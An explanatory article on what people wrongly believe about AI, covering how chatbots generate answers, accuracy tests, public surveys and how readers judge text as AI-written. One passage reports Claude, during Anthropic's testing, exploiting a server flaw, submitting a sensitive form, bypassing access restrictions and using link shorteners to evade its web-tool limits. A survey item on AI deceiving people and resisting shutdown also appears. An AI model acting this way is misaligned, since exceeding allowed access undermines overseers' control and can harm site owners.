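# What people wrongly believe AI can and cannot do

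## What counts as a misconception about AI

Misconceptions about artificial intelligence (AI) are beliefs about what AI systems do or how they work that measurements contradict. Common ones are that AI writing is clumsy and easy to recognize, that a chatbot looks its answers up in a database, that one silly mistake proves a system can't do hard tasks, and that someone must have checked an answer that reads well. People act on such beliefs. A teacher who thinks AI writing is easy to spot may falsely accuse a student of using AI, and a saver who thinks a chatbot consults official records may follow its bad tax advice. Research on these misconceptions has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

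A belief about AI is a misconception only if evidence contradicts it at the time a person holds it, so the same belief can be correct one year and a misconception a few years later. This definition excludes forecasts, such as the belief that AI will abolish most jobs, and moral judgments about whether anyone should use AI. It also excludes questions that no test yet settles, such as whether a chatbot has experiences.

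A belief about AI is usually part of a mental model, the picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will expect a source behind every answer, while someone who thinks of it as a phone's word-completion feature will expect it to fail at anything new.

A folk theory is a shared, informal explanation of how a technology works, which people often hold without stating it. The psychologist Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's education. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Some of the best-known ones began as careful expert arguments. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrots" in 2021 as shorthand for a broad critique of very large language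 models, covering their scale, the origin of their data and the harms of humanlike text. The claim that the models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. The phrase became a folk theory when people took it out of the argument and used it as a complete account of what these systems are.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred judgments and gets ninety right is well calibrated. If only sixty are right, the person is overconfident. Calibration also applies to confidence in a machine. If a system answers a certain kind of question correctly nine times in ten, a user who never checks its answers and a user who dismisses them all have both misjudged it.

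People both overestimate and underestimate what AI can do. The computer scientist Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American commentary on AI into several stock narratives and argues that "hype" leads the public to overtrust current systems while "denial" leads it to ignore useful ones. Morris counts the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the sources of hype, and Bender and the psychologist Gary Marcus among the deniers. Morris adds that warnings of catastrophe may also raise trust, because they present AI as enormously capable. The argument rests on a reading of the commentary and does not measure its effect on readers, but both errors recur wherever researchers have looked. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, calls them overclaiming and underclaiming. One person can make both errors about the same product, by dismissing a chatbot as mere autocomplete and then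 following its tax advice without checking it.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are products built around large language models, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers feed the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this through the whole collection. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020,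 the collection held around 500 billion words, which Sharoff equates to 56,000 years of human reading. Lin describes the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the text that keeps patterns of grammar, style, fact and argument but loses most of the exact wording.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet a very good assistant, so developers train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses. Then people compare replies, and developers train the model toward the kind people prefer, a technique usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both techniques change the same weights that store the model's knowledge.

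Once the product is in use, the weights stay fixed. A user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a rule picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The rule has a setting, the temperature *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 in a sentence about the capital of Australia. At a temperature of 1, it will name Sydney one time in ten. At 0.5, that falls to about one time in eighty, and at 2 it rises to one in four. This randomness is one reason the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next.

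The company then builds the model into a product with standing instructions, filters and tools. A model with a search tool can output a search request instead of a reply. The product runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for many rounds. Search brings in current facts, but the model still composes the answer token by token rather than looking it up in a database, and Sharoff points out that the result can depart from the documents supplied. Lin cites user studies in which people confuse generating an answer with searching for one, which is easy to do when a product does both in the same window.

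Such a product can hold information in three places: its weights, the text of the current conversation (the context), and outside storage such as user profiles, logs and document collections, from which it copies selected items into the context. No step in producing a sentence guarantees that it is true. Human raters reward what looks right to them, and search results may be wrong or go unused. A false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination.

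### Six misconceptions and the truth in them

Lin's list of six misconceptions follows from this description. Each misconception starts from something true about language models but confuses two things that the description distinguishes.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | Pretraining does consist of predicting the next token | The training exercise and the finished product |
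| Its output is the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the likeliest patterns in a huge body of text | Everything the model could produce and the samples a product's settings favor |
| It only memorizes its training text | Models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Compressed patterns in the weights and stored documents |
| It remembers everything about me, or it remembers nothing | Conversation does not change the weights, though products may keep records | Weights, context and outside storage |
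| Preference training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Products do have some separate filters that developers can switch off | Filters around the model and training that changes its weights |
| It thinks like a human, or it understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human body or mind | Competence at tasks and having beliefs, wishes and intentions |

The autocomplete belief is the easiest to test because developers can change the product without changing the model. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date knowledge, adding search results improved the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6% to 49.0%. Lin also cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genetics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. FreshQA is the cleaner comparison because it tested the same model with and without search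 results.

People who complain that AI output is bland have often noticed something real, but they are wrong to think it inevitable. Lin attributes the blandness mostly to product choices, such as low temperatures and training that favors safe phrasing. Lin also cites systems that produced unusual results, including FunSearch, which paired a language model with an automatic checker and discovered new mathematical constructions. In another experiment Lin cites, readers rated individual stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were more alike as a group.

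Whether a model has memorized a given passage is an empirical question. Models reproduce famous texts and boilerplate verbatim, but most of their other output recombines patterns from many sources, and anyone who needs to know which has happened must compare the passage with the originals. Similarly, checking a belief about an AI's memory requires finding out where the particular product stores information and for how long.

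The belief that censorship comes from a filter outside the model is half right for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. But some of the censorship is in the weights, so it remains when a user runs the model without the app. Independent groups have since retrained or edited those weights and removed many of the refusals with little loss of ability. Lin concludes that the censorship is partly built into the model but can be changed.

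The sixth belief fits the measurement test least well. Lin holds that current systems lack humanlike understanding and consciousness, but concedes that the framework does not settle whether they "genuinely understand". No experiment settles it either. Measurement can contradict the conclusions people draw about performance, such as "it understands nothing, so it cannot do this task" or "it talks like a person, so it will fail where a person would".

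Lin argues that experts hold folk theories too, citing the AI policies that academic publishers had in force on 1 April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science and the publisher SAGE both warned authors that some models know only material from before a certain date. The warning is true of a model without search, but it omits that many products now search the web, so the training date alone no longer shows what an answer draws on. Lin is somewhat hard on the publishers here, since both wrote "some" and SAGE wrote "might". Their flat statement that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" is a better example, because it presents an open question as settled in a document written by and for researchers.

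### What AI gets right and wrong in December 2026

To judge a belief about AI's reliability, we need to distinguish surface errors, which are mistakes of grammar, spelling or style, from false statements, which can appear in well-written text. Surface errors are now rare in AI text, as one would expect from systems trained on hundreds of billions of words of human prose, but false statements still occur. In *Can you trust AI?*, a test for the British consumer organization Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The real limit for these tax-free savings accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT did not point out the error and gave confident advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

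The rate of false answers depends heavily on the question and on what the tester counts. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test of short factual questions that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of questions and checked the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. They also became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". Oumi did not test whether users would have done better with ordinary search results.

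AI assistants do worse on questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, a result that is easy to misread as "45% were false". According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors. Sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25% of every other assistant's, according to the EBU and BBC. For questions about BBC news, ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37%.

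Models on sale at the same time can differ in accuracy as much as models a year apart. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured replies to real ChatGPT users with web browsing switched on. It found at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of replies from GPT-4o, the model most users had known, and in 4.8% of replies from GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Yet the rate was 22.0% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model that also worked in steps. Error rates also depend on whether one counts replies or individual claims. Of GPT-4o's individual claims, 12.9% were incorrect.

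Other tests examine how chatbots handle deliberate falsehoods. In 2025 the rating company NewsGuard put false news claims to leading chatbots and found that they had stopped declining to answer and gave wrong answers 35% of the time. In August 2026 *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported a joint test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so their results do not show a trend. In the same month the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) still found several models giving false information about fake images and viral claims, in some cases after it had published a correction.

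The most recent independent check is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from October 2026. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core falsehoods behind the sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old figures as current or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, and some changed from day to day.

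*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports little evidence that consulting chatbots made people less informed around the 2024 British general election, when about one voter in eight used one. The figures above might lead a reader to expect heavy chatbot users to end up misinformed, but in this case that expectation was too pessimistic.

AI systems now settle research questions that specialists had failed to answer. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logic puzzles where the task is to set each of *n* variables to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which for a hundred variables is more than a million trillion trillion. The hypothesis held that the worst cases always need exponential time (Cook, *The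 Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input, and Anthropic has a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

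OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still amounts to trying every combination on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. He also confirmed that the statement in OpenAI's Lean proof correctly expresses the intended result, which is a major theoretical achievement. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, that work relied heavily on earlier ideas from the mathematician Diego Córdoba.

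*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in the same month as the refutation, describes four kinds of things Claude should not have done during testing and the company's own use. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). These failures took skill, so they would surprise someone who expects AI to fail only by being clumsy.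 They would equally surprise someone who reads the proof as a sign of all-round good judgment. Morris argues that these models' strengths and weaknesses are distributed very differently from people's, so success in one area is a poor guide to the next.

Mathematics also shows how quickly a correct belief about AI's limits can become false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of those problems, showed that the model had only found solutions that were already published (Live in the Future, 2026). Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart, and Bloom co-wrote the companion paper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces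 AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Bloom still saw a vital role for humans in digesting and improving the proof.

The statement that language models do not settle famous open problems was true in October 2024 and still true a year later, when claims that GPT-5 had done so proved wrong. By October 2026 the statement was false. An exaggerated claim can also become more accurate over time. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their translation system had reached parity with professional translators, and others soon showed that the experiment behind the claim was flawed. Sharoff writes that the claim "looks much more reasonable in 2025".

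## Surveys of what people say they believe

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults in the United States and weighted the answers to match the population. Their report dealt mostly with attitudes to AI, but they also published the full data. The education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) used the data in *How do people think AI works?* to examine what people think a chatbot does.

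Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When asked what happens when someone types in a question, only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that the chatbot uses learned patterns and is "guessing what words should come next". Another 45% thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the word-guessing answer and 44% the database.

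Frequent users and college graduates were more likely to know how AI systems learn to write. Overall, 39% knew that the systems learn from huge amounts of text, 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. One possible reason is that the news often mentions companies training AI on books and websites, whereas a chat window doesn't show whether the program composed a reply or retrieved it.

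### Problems with the database question

The answer that Mishra scores as correct is a simplification. It fits pretraining and, roughly, the way a model builds a reply, but it leaves out the later stages of training, and "guessing" suggests that the model chooses words carelessly or almost at random.

The database answer is partly true. By August 2025 leading chatbots could search the web, so a person who had just watched ChatGPT look up a train timetable had good reason to think that it looks things up. That person would still be wrong about the "exact answer", because the model composes the reply itself, but this is a smaller mistake than believing that every reply is stored in a database. The 23% who thought that people typed in answers were also partly right, since developers do train models on instructions paired with good responses. The belief that programmers wrote the rules of writing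 has no similar basis in fact.

The 72% whom Mishra counts as wrong about what a chatbot does are wrong to quite different degrees. A better question would be whether the sentences in a reply existed before the user typed the request. People who picture a web search could answer that correctly, unlike those who picture a store of finished answers.

Mishra suspects the belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database leads people to trust them too much, because they assume the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but the poll doesn't test it. People know that databases contain mistakes, so someone can hold this belief and still doubt a chatbot's answers.

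### Knowing the word and knowing the fact

Mishra also found that only 51% could pick the meaning of "hallucination" as applied to AI, and concluded that half the public does not know AI can make things up. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

Two months later, in October 2025, University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers surveyed 2,519 American adults online and got what looks like the opposite result (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 65.6% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. Only 8.6% believed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up.

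The main reason for the difference is that the Searchlight question tested vocabulary. A person can know that chatbots make things up without knowing the engineers' term for it. Eom and colleagues asked the same people about both. While 74.4% accepted that a definitive answer might be wrong, only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, so at least 34.7% accepted the possibility of error without claiming to know the word. Mishra's conclusion therefore makes the public look much more ignorant than it is.

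Asking people whether they agree with a statement errs in the other direction. People can agree that an AI might be wrong without knowing anything about AI, because any source might be wrong. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statements a questionnaire contains. Eom and colleagues included some false statements, which people with this habit would get wrong. An average of 70% answered correctly on the two true statements above, compared with 56% on three false ones. The statements also differ in content, so the habit of agreeing may not explain the whole gap.

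The false statements are more informative than the true ones. Only 8.6% agreed that an internet connection stops AI from making things up, but 14.9% agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and 18.0% agreed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. People who agreed with either of the last two may accept that AI makes mistakes but blame the user for them. Between 20% and 36% chose "neither agree nor disagree" on each of these five statements, so the share who disagreed with a false statement is always much smaller than the share who did not agree with it.

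Before they answered, the Wisconsin respondents had also read a short description of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They read that such systems create new content by learning patterns from existing data, which may have helped some of them to doubt that these systems simply retrieve facts.

Although the same questionnaire had earlier described some AI as working without human supervision, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. The statement is true if it means that a person usually starts the task, but false if it means that the system takes only the steps a person asked for. Anthropic, for example, has described Claude working around restrictions on real websites. Eom and colleagues did not ask which meaning people had in mind, so at most 41.5% held the false belief.

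*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 Americans that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, rather than being asked to agree or disagree with statements. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Half the participants read only about the situation and then described something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal that contained nuts) and judged how likely such an event was in real life.

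When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 26.7% of their answers mentioned hallucination and 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. They rarely mentioned malicious use or companies collecting data improperly, although several scenarios concerned those problems. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they meet as users and overlook those that begin with a developer's decisions. The study's design probably added to this, as the researchers acknowledge, because most scenarios put the participant in the role of the user, and few people imagine themselves acting maliciously.

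The results from the three surveys range from about a quarter to three quarters, depending on what people had to do:

| What people had to do | Share who showed awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that a definitive answer might still be wrong | 74.4% | Eom and colleagues |
| Reject the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up | 67.6% | Eom and colleagues |
| Pick the meaning of "hallucination" from a list | 51% | Mishra |
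| Say that they know what "hallucinating" means | 39.7% | Eom and colleagues |
| Mention hallucination unprompted as something that could go wrong | 26.7% | Li and colleagues |

The lowest figure comes from the most experienced sample, Li and colleagues' participants, 93% of whom used generative AI. The other three quarters may still have known about hallucination, because each person described only one thing that could go wrong in one situation, and in many situations another risk was more obvious. But the figure may be closer to what matters in practice, because nobody reminds users that an answer could be false when they read it.

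### What "AI" brings to mind

Most of these questions concern chatbots, but many polls simply ask about "AI". The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and for the first time asked what technology comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models in general.

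Only 3% of respondents thought first of search engines when asked about AI. Yet 60% of the same sample said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). So when pollsters ask about AI, many people may not be thinking of the AI they encounter most often.

The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44% in two years. Chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question. Before 2026, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. It now asks whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could have said yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording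 probably did not cause the increase.

### Which tasks people think AI can do

In the autumn of 2025 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whether AI could already do each of 16 things, would be able to in some number of years, or never would. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Many respondents knew that AI can already recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

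The firm classed 24% of people as high in knowledge (12 to 16 correct answers), 61% as moderate (8 to 11) and 15% as low (7 or fewer). If an answer counted as correct whenever a person rightly judged whether AI could yet do the thing, someone tossing a coin for each answer would get eight right on average. About 56% of people answering this way would land in the moderate group and 4% in the high group. The public did better than that, but someone who knows almost nothing could still score as moderate.

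Some of the scoring is also open to dispute. Bryson Gillette counted it as correct to say that AI cannot feel genuine emotions, which most researchers believe but no test has settled. It also counted it as correct to say that AI cannot run a successful company. That claim can be tested, but the right answer may change with the next generation of systems.

The public and AI researchers disagree about which tasks would require an AI to have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in May 2024. The median estimate of the probability that AI systems of the time had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. But most of the public thought an AI would need it to work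 as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the survey's list that most of the researchers thought required it.

Someone who thinks that judges need feelings and that machines have none will conclude that no machine can do a judge's work. Researchers cannot currently test whether AI has feelings, but they can test whether it can reach sound verdicts or write a good long novel. The survey did not ask people to predict whether AI could do such work, so it shows only a premise from which many would conclude that it can't.

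*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a similar gap over creativity. Among 212 members of the public, 74% strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey responses, so the sample is not representative of either group. Respondents may also have meant different things by "creative". Tests can show that AI is creative if the word means producing new combinations of ideas, but a good story from a chatbot is not evidence of creativity if the word means expressing an intention drawn from one's own life.

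People are more willing to credit AI with social skills. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), Mathur, Liang and colleagues asked 200 American adults in April 2026 to think of the most advanced AI agents they knew of. Participants readily described these agents as socially intelligent, mostly because of how the agents behaved. Few thought the agents had intentions.

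An older poll by the research firm Public First, taken when only about 13% of Americans regularly used a chatbot, found nearly the reverse. People then thought language models were best at mathematics and weakest at sounding sympathetic. This fits the traditional picture of a computer, which calculates well and has no feeling for people, but it described the chatbots of the time poorly. Models have since become very strong at mathematics, so people who never changed their minds are now right about that half of the belief.

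### How much people say they trust AI

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026 how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. Only 3% said almost all of the time, 18% said most of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. These figures had barely changed from a year earlier.

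These answers can't be marked right or wrong, because the question does not specify a system or a kind of information. Judging by the Oumi and EBU tests, "hardly ever" is much too harsh for Google's AI summaries on short factual questions, while "most of the time" may be too generous for chatbots' answers about the news. Someone who answered "only some of the time" may understand that accuracy varies in this way, or may have picked the most cautious answer.

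Small changes in wording greatly change the answers. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.8% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems are capable of producing reliable content, while only about a fifth of Quinnipiac's respondents said they trust AI most or almost all of the time. Both results can be true, since a system capable of reliable work can still often fail to deliver it, and a newspaper could truthfully report either one.

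In the Quinnipiac poll, 56% were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from one made by AI. The poll did not test whether they could, but 28% said they had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated.

### Who holds which belief

Education has the most consistent connection with correct answers. In the Searchlight data, college graduates did better than others on questions about how AI learns and what "hallucination" means. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 53% of high scorers had been to college, while 78% of low scorers had not. People with less education also trusted AI less. Quinnipiac found that 32% of adults without a four-year degree thought they could hardly ever trust information from AI, compared with 19% of graduates. Among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, the figure was 44%. Distrust of AI is therefore a poor sign that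 someone understands how it goes wrong.

Younger adults are far more familiar with chatbots than older adults. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about them, compared with 20% of those 65 and over, and three in ten older adults had heard nothing at all (Pew Research Center, 2026). About three in ten adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of the oldest group. In the Searchlight data, Gen Z was the most likely to know that AI learns from text, while older people tended to think that programmers wrote the rules.

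Older people did well, however, on Bryson Gillette's questions about what AI can do. People aged 55 and over made up 47% of the high scorers, and people aged 18 to 34 made up 36% of the low scorers. This may be because the questions covered deceiving people and resisting shutdown, which a generally wary person would get right without special knowledge. High scorers were indeed more worried about advanced AI than low scorers. Frequent users and people who called themselves advanced or expert in AI held views closer to those of the low scorers, which suggests that self-rated expertise is a weak guide to knowledge.

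Younger people were also much more confident about spotting fake videos. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% of Gen Z felt at least somewhat confident, compared with 35% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). Yet 38% of Gen Z and 18% of boomers said they had unknowingly shared an AI video. Younger people may share more videos or be more likely to find out afterwards, so this does not prove that they are worse at spotting fakes.

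Surprisingly, users were no more likely than non-users to know what "hallucination" means. 52% of non-users and 49% of users knew, a gap smaller than the poll's margin of error of 3.2 points for the whole sample. Users and non-users differ more in attitude. Li and colleagues found that users overwhelmingly thought well of generative AI's abilities, while most non-users did not. Non-users were also more likely to mention that companies had trained it on other people's work without permission.

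Comparisons of chatbot users and non-users are hard to interpret because users also tend to be younger and richer. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and 66% of upper-income adults did, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. If young people know more about AI for other reasons, users would appear better informed even if using a chatbot had taught them nothing. A real benefit of use could also go unseen if users had picked up false beliefs elsewhere. Only a study that follows the same people before and after they start using AI could separate these effects.

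Even the share of people who say they don't use AI depends on the question. In February 2026, Pew found that 51% of adults did not use chatbots. A month later, Quinnipiac interviewers read out eight activities, such as researching a topic or creating an image, and 27% said they had never used AI tools for any of them. Naming the activities probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget, and "AI tools" covers more than chatbots.

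### What surveys cannot show

People can answer a multiple-choice question without ever having thought about the subject. In the Searchlight question on what a chatbot does, the four shares add up to 100%, so nobody is recorded as not knowing. Random guesses would split evenly among the four options. Only 6% chose the option about a person in the background, so at most 24% of the sample could have guessed at random. Even at that limit, 39% of the sample would have chosen the database, and 22% the word-guessing answer, for some other reason.

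But people who don't know an answer usually pick the one that sounds most plausible, and a computer looking something up sounds very plausible. Many of the 45% who chose the database answer may have formed that belief only when they read the question. The result is still useful, because they might form the same belief when they first use a chatbot, but it is a weaker finding than 45% of Americans already believing it. Asking people how sure they were would help to separate those who already held the belief from those who formed it on the spot.

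People may also mean different things by "AI". On 30 October 2025 Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, used a question from the polling firm Ipsos to ask 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of fitness trackers, search algorithms or medical devices. Of the 64% who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

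Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. But the interviews came after the answers, so some people may have named lost jobs to justify a dislike they already had. The repeat also did not match the original very well. Ipsos found 42% on one side and 41% on the other, while Second Raven found 50% and 20%. The interviews do show that people who give the same answer may be judging quite different things, which can't be seen in a poll that reports only the total.

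Surveys record only the behavior that people know about and report. Quinnipiac found that 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, although only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist who commented on the poll for the university, called this contradiction "striking", but someone who distrusts AI and checks everything it produces is behaving sensibly. The poll did not ask about checking, and if it had, people would have reported only the checks they remembered making. Similarly, the 28% who admitted to sharing an AI video include only people who eventually found out that it was AI-generated.

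## What makes people say a text was written by AI

Wikipedia has a large record of people judging particular texts and giving their reasons, which polls can't provide. When a volunteer editor suspects that a chatbot wrote an article, the editor can add a tag that displays a warning on the page and has space for an explanation. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, analyzed all 11,882 tags added to the English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. About half, 6,046, included a reason, and nearly all of those date from December 2025 or later.

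The researchers, most of them at the University of Vermont, also collected 74 surveys from high school students and undergraduates at workshops between June and October 2026. Some students answered both before and after a workshop, so the surveys may come from as few as 44 people. The surveys included three open questions about what signs make something seem AI-generated, what AI writing is like, and why someone in a short sample conversation might have replied "this feels very chatgpt".

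Both groups cited features of the text, such as dashes and unusual words, and problems with its content. They also cited guesses about the author and vague impressions such as "soulless" or "AI-y". Only the editors cited outside authorities, such as a detection program or Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing.

### Opposite signs of the same thing

More than 90% of the students said they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about the signs. Some described AI writing as flowery and full of uncommon words, others as plain and unsophisticated. Some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took a lack of mistakes as a sign. One student wrote both that AI uses extremely formal grammar and that it makes many grammatical errors.

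The students agreed most that AI text is neutral, describing it as unemotional, lacking opinions and unwilling to take a side. By contrast, Wikipedia editors' most consistent reason for marking articles as AI-generated was that they had a "promotional tone" or were "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues explain this by what each group expects, and suggest that people often call a text AI-generated because it doesn't fit its setting. People expect friends who are chatting to care about the subject and an encyclopedia to be neutral, so a balanced, detached reply stands out in a chat and enthusiasm stands out in an encyclopedia. The wording of the answers supports this, since people often complained that a text was "too detailed" or "overly formal", rather than just detailed or formal. One student objected to grammar that was unnecessary in a text message.

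But the two groups were also thinking of different texts. A chatbot may well give bland, balanced replies to questions about friendship and inflate the importance of its subject when asked for an encyclopedia article. If so, both groups were describing AI correctly. Morgenstern and colleagues did not check who wrote any of the texts, so they can't rule this out.

The account also covers only some of the evidence. The researchers drew up 472 labels for the signs that editors named, and classed 158 of those labels as complaints about fit. Many of the rest concern signs that would look suspicious anywhere, such as references to sources that don't exist. Invented references are much stronger evidence of AI than an enthusiastic tone, since any football fan could write enthusiastically about their club.

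The survey may have suggested some of the students' answers. Just before it asked them to describe AI writing in their own words, it gave them a list of adjectives to choose from, including "formal", "friendly" and "direct". Neutrality was not on the list, which makes the finding about it more convincing.

In the sample conversation, Person A says that it is never acceptable to ghost someone (cut off contact without explanation). Person B replies that it can be justified, for example when safety is at stake, and Person A answers "this feels very chatgpt". Some students pointed to Person B's dashes and lack of bias. Others thought that Person A disliked the answer and wanted to end the argument. Calling a text AI-generated can therefore be a way to dismiss its author, whether or not the speaker believes that AI wrote it.

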